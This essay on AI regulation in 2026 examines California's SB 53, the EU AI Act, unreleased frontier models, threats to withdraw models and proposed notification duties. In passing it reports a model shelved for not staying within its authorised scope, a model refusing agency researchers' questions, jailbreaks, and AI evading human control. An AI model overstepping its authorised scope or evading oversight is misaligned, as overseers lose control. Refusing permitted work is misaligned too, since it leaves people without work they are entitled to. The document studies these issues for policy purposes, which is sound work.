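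Their remaining concern, that authorities can't find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do, is somewhat overstated for the EU. If the Commission's reading of Article 52 is right, developers of the largest models must identify themselves during training at the latest, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. New York's filing requirement will also help show which developers the law covers. Officials should therefore have less trouble finding the companies, but they will still know little about the models, because the EU's early notice may contain only a computing estimate and the American states ask for summaries instead of test data.

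Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, they describe it as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what the companies claim. Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism for verifying those claims. The text of the law supports Kwon and Casper on the summaries of internal risk, since a developer chooses what to summarise and need not send the supporting evidence. Whistleblowers may expose a false summary, but only if they notice it and are willing to come forward.

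The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Ziosi and colleagues also think California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. More than a year after the law passed, they still treat how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports as choices for the state to make, so it is too early to say how well the law works. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

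The California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A new computing threshold would change which developers the law covers, but their public reports would still be due only at deployment.

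## What happened when developers announced models they did not release?

Anthropic employees began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Later that year, the public learned of three OpenAI models before, or instead of, their release. The developers were legally required to disclose some of what outsiders learned about these models, but they chose to disclose most of it.

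### Six weeks inside Anthropic

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement, the company then spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting employees use it widely. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before, and wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February.

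*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, calls this review an important detail that others overlooked. The review was short, though, and Anthropic found some problems in its safety processes only after employees had started using the model. By April they were using it heavily for coding, research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of the model causing serious harm by its own actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

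Some outsiders also had the model before the announcement. Anthropic gave it to government organisations and other testers, and wrote on 7 April that many of its partners had been using it for several weeks.

### The announcement and the wait for access

Anthropic's evidence included three sets of flaws that software maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without finding the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. Programmers could look up the fixes and confirm that the flaws were real, but they could not confirm that the model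 had found them with little human help.

Britain's AI Security Institute could run its own tests on Mythos Preview, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, reports that Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed the attack and that it averaged 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

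Governments had very different levels of access to the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Britain's AI minister said his government had already acted on the institute's findings. It also reports that POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. The German agency had not been able to test it. In the United States, the White House considered an executive order that would require the government to vet models before release.

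The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its most advanced cyber AI model. By 12 May, they had met four or five times, but the Commission still had no access. OpenAI had just shared its own cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with EU authorities. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports two possible reasons, neither related to what EU law required. The White House opposed wider access because of security concerns. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might want only testers with a proven record, which the British institute had and the EU's AI Office did not.

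European banks were among the most alarmed. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that the model could expose flaws so quickly that failures might spread through a closely connected sector still running on old software. JPMorganChase and other large American banks already had access to it. European banks benefited whenever Microsoft or the Linux developers fixed a widely used program, but they could not use the model to look for flaws in software that only they ran.

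On 1 June, almost eight weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited unnamed people who said Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. By 17 June ENISA had access, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which complained that the agency had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab".

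Mythos Preview is a different model from Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in two forms in June. Anthropic gave selected partners a version with some safeguards removed, also called Mythos 5, and gave the public a more restricted version called Fable 5. A US government order soon suspended Fable 5. In October, Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access.

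### What the law required of Anthropic

The companies in Project Glasswing were to use Mythos Preview mainly to find and fix flaws in their own software, not to evaluate the model. Under California's definition, Anthropic had therefore probably deployed the model and owed a transparency report, even though the public could not use it. This assumes that training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which is likely for what was then Anthropic's most capable model. The system card that Anthropic published on the day of the announcement covers much of what such a report must contain.

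A report in April may have been too late for the partners that already had access. If they had spent the preceding weeks mainly testing the model for Anthropic, no report was due until April. If they had mainly been repairing their own software, the report was due when they began. The announcement fits either possibility, because Anthropic called it a "research preview" but also described partners doing defensive work with the model.

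Anthropic also had to review catastrophic risk before using the model extensively inside the company, and to send California a summary of any assessment of that risk. The 24-hour test may have been part of the review, but outsiders can't tell because the summaries are confidential.

California's law did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. CMS points out that the law does not explicitly ban releasing a model that poses catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its own safety policy did not require the decision either. Anthropic voluntarily restricted the model, published the hashes, and promised to report within 90 days on lessons from the project.

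Anthropic's obligations in the EU depend largely on whether it had placed the model on the market. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not done so, and that a release would have brought binding obligations. But The Decoder cites a passage from the EU's guidelines under which a developer that only uses a model internally has still placed it on the market if that use is "essential" to something the developer offers customers in the EU, or if it has consequences for the rights of people there.

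Anthropic sells other Claude models in the EU, and its employees used Mythos Preview to write code and help train models. Mythos Preview might therefore be part of how Anthropic produces what it sells there. But it is harder to show that this use is "essential", since Anthropic was selling Claude in Europe before Mythos Preview existed. A regulator would have to identify a product or service that depended on the new model. On the public evidence, Caroli's view is stronger for the first weeks.

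The argument that Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market became weaker as more organisations got access. If engineers at Amazon or Microsoft used the model in the EU, Anthropic had supplied it to users there, and ENISA became an EU user in any case when it was given access in June. CMS suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably did not involve such testing. This is doubtful, because the partners were looking for flaws in software that people were already using.

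Anthropic may also have owed the Commission a notice much earlier, when it trained Mythos. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, the notice was due if Anthropic planned an ordinary EU release at that time, and a later decision not to release the model would not have cancelled the duty. The AI Office did not say whether its regular talks with Anthropic covered Mythos.

The Commission had little power to insist on access that spring because, as CMS notes, it could not yet fine a developer that failed to make a model available for evaluation.

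### Did Anthropic keep its own promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. A new version took effect on 24 February, the day employees got access to Mythos Preview. This version commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports must cover some internal models as well as public ones.

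Anthropic also promised to discuss a new model's risks between reports when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. It promised to do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

A critic argued in the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that Anthropic had probably broken the promise about public deployment. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, but its launch partners had received the model weeks earlier. The policy does not define public deployment, but the critic saw no principled way to count access for the 40 additional organisations as public but not access for companies like Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, whose software reaches most of the internet.

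One commenter replied that a model is publicly deployed only when the general public can use it. On that reading, the promise did not apply even on 7 April, and Anthropic published the discussion voluntarily. Others answered that Anthropic itself had cited the promise in the system card when explaining its decisions. The system card supports both sides, since Anthropic wrote there that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners" but also, in a footnote, that "the model has not been released".

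The critic is right that there is little reason to distinguish between the two groups of companies. But the commenter's reading of "public" is more ordinary, and if it is correct, neither group's access was a public deployment. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic broke this promise.

The 30-day promise is even harder to apply. The period starts only when Anthropic determines that the internal model poses the additional risk, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Thirty days from 24 February ended in late March, but Anthropic would have been late only if it had made the determination before 8 March. It is also unclear whether a risk that is very low but higher than before counts as significant. The critic considered this part of the case uncertain.

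Anthropic has admitted to missing its own deadlines before. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy lists several lapses from the first year, including a set of tests completed three days late. The log was last updated on 29 April and does not mention the complaint about Mythos Preview.

In May, Anthropic revised its rules on when to publish an analysis of a single model. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company compares a new internal model with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed. The 30-day deadline still runs from when Anthropic makes its determination, so the company can postpone it by taking longer to decide.

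Breaking this promise would not necessarily break the law, even though California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Anthropic covers California's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer that uses separate documents in this way can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one the state enforces.

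### OpenAI's unreleased models

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model because it worried that people would misuse the model's ability to write fairly convincing text. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* describes this as a general precaution, because OpenAI did not know what effects text on demand would have, whereas Anthropic knew of specific flaws that attackers could use. OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could delay later versions but not withdraw those it had already released.

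In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, a less definite statement than Anthropic's announcement. A developer could truthfully say this about a very capable model or a weaker one it had not tested well enough. Outsiders could not tell which from the statement alone, though OpenAI planned to give some of them access for testing.

No law in California or the EU required OpenAI to make the statement, and its notice to the White House was also voluntary. California's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk applied to the statement, but a company that admits it is unsure can more easily show that it acted in good faith.

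On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October). Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone can run that check without trusting OpenAI or using its model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem checked is the one stated in the paper. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

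The manuscripts were therefore much easier to check than the statement about Astra. They are still incomplete evidence of what the model can do, because readers cannot tell from a correct proof how many attempts failed first or how much people helped. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish them. They endangered nobody, and neither did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's mathematician presented.

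In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Readers had only a press account of those tests and could not inspect the results.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra exposes a weakness in California's law. The transparency report is due only at deployment, so a developer that decides a model is too dangerous to deploy doesn't have to publish one. The public may therefore learn less about the models that most worry developers than about the ones they release. The state would still receive the developer's confidential summaries of internal risk. Anthropic would not have had to publish a report on Mythos Preview either if it had kept the model entirely to itself.

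A developer can fill this gap by promising to report regularly. On 14 August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The disclosure was part of a 186-page Risk Report that Anthropic published under its own policy. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not verify the scores, and the report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before the disclosure.

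The table compares the six cases. It leaves out the notice that a developer may have to give the European Commission when it trains a large model for the EU market.

| Case | Evidence offered | Who could check it | Legal duties | Voluntary steps | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Smaller versions of the model | Anyone, for the versions already published | No law specific to such models | Staged release | Researchers debated whether OpenAI should have withheld it |
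| Mythos Preview | Fixed flaws, hashes, test results | Maintainers, partners, selected government testers | California: transparency report, probably, and internal-risk duties; EU: disputed | Restricted access, reports of flaws | Britain tested it; the EU sought access; the White House considered vetting models |
| GPT-6 Astra, August statement | OpenAI's account of its own assessment | Selected testers | No duty to make the statement, but a ban on misleading claims | Public warning, notice to the White House, pause of some work | A White House official confirmed the notice |
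| Mathematics manuscripts | 722 papers, many with Lean proofs | Anyone, for the Lean proofs; mathematicians, for the rest | No duty to publish | Publication of the papers | Press coverage |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press account of internal tests | OpenAI | California: internal-risk duties, but no public report without deployment | Cancelled release | Press coverage |
| Model 2 | Anthropic's test results and risk analysis | Anthropic | California: internal-risk duties, but no public report without deployment | Disclosure in a Risk Report | Outside commentators examined Anthropic's reasoning |

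### Was any of this a threat?

None of these developers made a threat, because none made a demand backed by a harm that it controlled. The August statement about Astra came closest among the OpenAI cases. It concerned a serious danger, and OpenAI controlled who could use the model, but the company did not ask anyone to do anything to avoid the danger. The mathematics manuscripts contained no warning of harm.

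thezvi observes that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws that Mythos Preview found. By the Tallinn Manual's standard for states, though, the ability alone is not a threat, and Anthropic communicated the opposite intention by reporting flaws to the people who could fix them.

Anthropic had power over the Europeans who wanted access. They believed that their banks and agencies were more exposed without the model, and Anthropic could have given them access sooner. But when the Commission's spokesman described its meetings with Anthropic, he didn't mention any demand from the company. If Anthropic had offered access on condition that the Commission drop an investigation, it would have been using the model to coerce the Commission.

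OpenAI gained no comparable power by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the public had never had access to the model and so nobody had come to rely on it.

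## Should a threat to shut down or withhold a model trigger duties?

A developer can threaten to withdraw a model from the customers or governments that use it. A government can threaten to stop a developer from supplying its model to anyone. Both are shutdown threats, but they put different people at risk, and a law that deals with one may do nothing about the other. (States also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, which is a matter of military deterrence.)

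A developer can also threaten to withhold its next model while still training it. A bank that has built its fraud checks around one developer's models may fear missing the next model as much as losing the current one, especially if competing banks will get the next one.

### How dependence becomes leverage

A customer that can quickly replace a model has little to fear from losing it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe a person's freedom as what the person could do or be with the resources available, and treat an AI system as one of those resources. They have individuals in mind, but the idea also fits organisations. If the hospitals in the earlier example can easily buy another model to schedule surgery, losing the current one barely changes what they can do. If they can't, and they have dismissed the staff who used to do the scheduling, they may have to cancel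 operations.

The time a customer has to switch models matters as much as the availability of substitutes. Suppose a hospital would lose $10 million if its model stopped tonight, but only $2 million if it had three months to install another. A developer that can credibly threaten to stop tonight can demand almost $10 million extra, because the hospital would lose more by refusing. If the law guaranteed three months' service, the developer could demand at most $2 million extra, which is the ordinary cost of changing suppliers and would remain under any notice period.

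### Worse off than what?

Philosophers often explain a coercive threat as a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline unless they comply. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) shows that the baseline can determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In one example, a drug user's regular supplier, who normally charges $20, says that today he will hand over the drugs only if the user beats somebody up. Nozick calls this a threat because the user could normally buy the drugs. If a stranger made the same proposal after the police had arrested the regular supplier, it would be an offer, because the user had no reason to expect anything from the stranger.

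What normally happens can be a poor baseline. Nozick also imagines an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is never to be beaten. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) argues that the baseline should generally be what people have a right to.

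These baselines give different answers when the hospital's contract expires and the developer will renew it only at twice the price. The demand is a threat compared with last year's terms, because it makes the hospital worse off, but it is only hard bargaining compared with what the hospital has a right to, because the old price ended with the old contract. If the contract still had a year to run, the demand would be a threat on either baseline.

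A legislature can also change whether a threat to withhold a model is coercive. If it gives hospitals a right to three months' service at the old price, a developer that threatens to stop tonight is threatening to take away something they are owed. Lawmakers therefore can't decide whether to create a duty to provide that service just by asking whether the threat is coercive, because the answer depends partly on whether the duty exists.

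### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, depends largely on the baseline. The department had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not safe for either use and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

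On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This met all three of the earlier tests for a threat, because Hegseth announced a harm, controlled it and attached a demand.

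Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military. The existing terms had never permitted the two disputed uses, so Anthropic was taking nothing away from the department. The accusation holds only if the department was entitled to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, and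 Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

The two parts of the government's threat differ when measured against the baselines. Ending Anthropic's contracts would leave the company worse off than before, but no company has a right to keep a customer. Forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with Anthropic took away business that was never the department's to give. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made much the same distinction on 27 August, holding that the department could choose another supplier but that the broader measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

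The government also depended on the company it was punishing. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. Other agencies dropped Claude within days. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That information would have been more useful before the decision to disable Claude.

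### Who could switch Claude off?

A developer's threat to shut down a model is credible only if the developer can carry it out. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that, once it has supplied the model, it cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the department asks it to do. The government never rebutted this evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the department would test before using it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even its two restrictions.

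The government has since backed away from Michael's claim. But on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas this Act covers interference by "any person". The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates.

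Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the department feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The California court had discussed a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and gave it little weight. The centres had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. One of the three judges in Washington dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

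Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

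In the D.C. Circuit's view, a supplier can be a risk even if it makes no threat and has no off switch, because its model may refuse a task at a bad moment. Notice of a shutdown would not reduce that risk. The developer would help more by telling the customer, before delivery, which tasks it has trained the model to refuse. The customer could then test for other refusals and decide whether to rely on the model.

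### Ninety minutes to withdraw Fable 5

In June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and according to Mondaq it had 90 minutes to comply. The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to admit only US citizens, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

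The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have known things it did not share. The company did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

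The Commerce Department allowed a limited set of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Some accounts count 19 days, probably because Anthropic promised, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026), to start restoring access on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

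Whether the government coerced Anthropic into those commitments again depends on the baseline. If Anthropic had a right to sell the model, the government took that right away and returned it in exchange for concessions. If exporting such a model had always required the government's consent, the government was setting conditions for that consent. Without published standards, this is hard to judge, because Anthropic could not have known beforehand what it had to do to keep selling its model.

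The customers had even less warning and no part in the dispute. Mondaq describes a lawsuit in which Legion, a legal technology company, claims that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly affected its business. A law requiring developers to give notice would not have helped Legion, because Anthropic itself had only 90 minutes' warning.

### Seventy-six days for Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a much longer warning. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the shutoff date. The announcement does not confirm that access ended on that date. SpaceX, which acquired Cursor, has its own AI models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor's subsidiary.

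OpenAI's announcement of the withdrawal was a threat only if Cursor could have kept its access by meeting some condition. This matters for deciding whether OpenAI was putting pressure on Cursor, but very little to a programmer who relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor and needed time to try others. A duty triggered only by threats would not protect customers whose supplier leaves without demanding anything.

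### What telephone companies and banks have to do

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, an American telephone company that wants to discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community must first get a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that this will not harm the public convenience and necessity. The FCC must notify the Secretary of Defense and the governors of the affected states of the application, and they have a right to be heard on it. The FCC can authorise a temporary or emergency discontinuance without the usual procedure, but the company must still request authorisation.

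A similar permission rule would go too far for AI. A telephone line rarely becomes dangerous to the people who use it, but a developer may discover that a model is leaking patients' records or attacking other computers. The developer should not have to wait to shut the model down while an official decides whether the public needs it. The official would also have to understand the danger, which the developer would usually know more about.

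The European Union puts most of the burden on the customer. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support their critical or important functions. These firms must make and test plans for moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house. Their contracts must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. Suppliers must also agree to report developments that could seriously affect their ability to provide it.

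An exit plan helps a customer no matter who stops the model. A European bank that had prepared to fall back on an older Claude model, or on another company's model, could have used its plan on the evening of 12 June. A duty on Anthropic to give notice would not have helped the bank. Exit plans cost money, though, and a small hospital may have neither the staff to write one nor the bargaining power to obtain a transition period. The EU's rules cover only financial firms, so hospitals would need their own.

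### Notice with an exception for emergencies

Suppose a law required developers to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing a hosted model from anyone who uses it to run an essential service. The notice would go to the customer and, in confidence, to an authority that could help arrange a substitute. A developer that reasonably believed continued access would cause serious harm could withdraw the model immediately, but would have to give the authority its reasons within three days.

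The rule works well for the hospital whose developer demands a more expensive contract. The developer can still make the demand, but it can't lawfully stop the service immediately, so it loses most of its leverage. Nobody has to decide whether the demand was coercive, because the duty is the same whether the developer is greedy or losing money on the contract. This is a reason for the planned withdrawal, rather than the threat, to trigger the duty. If threats had to be reported, a developer might have to notify the authority every time a salesperson said the current price couldn't last. A bluffing developer would owe no notice under the withdrawal rule, but a customer that knew the rule would have less reason to give in.

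The exception has to be generous enough that developers use it. Engineers who find a dangerous fault should not have to weigh the danger against a fine for being wrong. The law could protect them if their belief was reasonable at the time, much as California's SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Even so, the rule might lead a cautious company to spend hours consulting its lawyers. If a model has escaped its developer's control, the harm from that delay might outweigh the rule's benefit to all the hospitals it protects.

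A developer could also abuse a generous exception by calling a commercial dispute an emergency. The report to the authority would make this harder. If the developer says the model is dangerous but keeps selling it to everyone else, the authority has reason to doubt the explanation. But some dangers come from a single customer, such as one that uses the model to break into other companies' computers. In that case, the developer should be able to point to what the customer did.

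When a developer objects to a lawful use, a reasonable compromise would let it refuse that use immediately but require it to continue the rest of the service for the 90-day notice period. Requiring it to keep serving the disputed use might make it take part in something it considers seriously wrong, while letting it leave at once whenever it had a moral objection would give its customers little protection. Anthropic's position was close to this compromise, since it refused two uses and offered to help with the move to another supplier. It would have owed no notice about those two uses, because it had never allowed them.

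A notice duty could still expose developers to retaliation, because the authority that learns of a refusal may be part of the government that wanted the use. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that the government could use FASCSA against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A notice law would therefore need to forbid officials from excluding a company because of its notice, and the notice should go to an authority that doesn't buy from the company.

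The rule would do little about a threat to withhold the next model. Customers have no right to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a duty to supply it could push a developer to release a model it had found unsafe, as OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra to be. Customers could reasonably ask how long the current model will remain available. If the developer guaranteed access until a set date, a bank could refuse the terms for the new model and still have time to look for another supplier.

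The rule also does not bind governments, which caused the year's most abrupt shutdown. Lawmakers could require an agency that orders a withdrawal to give the developer written reasons and enough time to warn its customers, again with an exception for emergencies. The government would probably have claimed the exception for Fable 5, but it would have had to explain itself in writing within days. It would have had more trouble claiming an emergency in the supply-chain case, because Hegseth let Anthropic's service continue for up to six months.

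American law already imposes duties of this kind. Before using the supply-chain law at issue in California, Hegseth had to consult officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. He announced the designation on social media on 27 February, three days before the date on the memorandum justifying it. The law that the D.C. Circuit considered also requires procedures before an exclusion takes effect. The judges found that the department had not followed them but treated this as a harmless error, so the exclusion stood. A government's duty to give notice will protect developers and their customers only if a court can set aside an order issued without notice.

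## What notification duties have been proposed, and what would set them off?

Customers need a warning when a developer withdraws a model they rely on. When a developer finds a new ability in a model that no outsider has used, other people, such as the makers of software the model could break into, may also need a warning. They can't discover the ability themselves, so they depend on the developer, or an authority it has told, to warn them.

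Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several notification duties since 2024. The proposals differ mostly in what triggers the duty, but also in who receives the information and how much of it stays secret.

### The first sight of a major capability

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that a developer should inform the public when it first observes that a model has reached a novel and major capability. The developer's own safety plan would determine what counts as major. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote the commentary. They disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024, but agreed that the public knew too little about what developers were building.

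The developer would disclose a new capability, such as a model's ability to break into a company's network without human help, but not the training technique or data behind it. Kokotajlo and Ball set no deadline in days, because the duty begins when the developer observes the capability. They thought companies could adopt the measure voluntarily or Congress could require it.

They also suggested that the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could publish the news without naming the developer. An anonymous notice would not advertise the developer, so the developer would have less reason to exaggerate. But a browser maker who read it would not know whom to ask for help unless CAISI put them in touch with the developer. Anonymity might not last, since only a few companies build frontier models and journalists would try to guess which one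 it was.

### Telling defenders first

Coordinated disclosure, proposed in 2024, would inform people in a different order. It borrows from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainer privately before publishing. The trigger is evidence of a dual-use capability, one that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health but might also help defenders. The definition comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, whose examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

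A "finder", often the developer, reports the evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator screens the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", mainly groups of agencies that know the field. Reports stay private at first, so that defenders have as much time as possible before everyone else hears about the capability.

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can take over the control software of water plants. The coordinator would first alert the agencies responsible for water and for cybersecurity, because attackers would learn where to look from an immediate public announcement. The agencies could then ask the developer to use the same model to find flaws in the plants' systems.

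Outside researchers can also be finders. This matters little for a frontier model that only its developer can use, but it extends the scheme to tools such as freely available biology software, where an outsider's improvement might make it easier to design a pathogen.

Anthropic has proposed a reporting duty for evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, an independent evaluator who concludes that a model poses an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report that relays Reuters and Politico. The developer could not delay the notice by being slow to reach its own conclusion. However, the draft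 sets the same high casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. An evaluator who waits until such a risk is imminent may leave the department little time to respond.

### Abilities that come before the dangerous one

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, would start notification earlier. They divide a dangerous capability into partial, "precursory" ones and place these in zones according to how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A sequence for cyberattacks could, for example, be recognising known flaws, finding unknown ones, writing code to exploit them, and finally attacking a whole network unaided.

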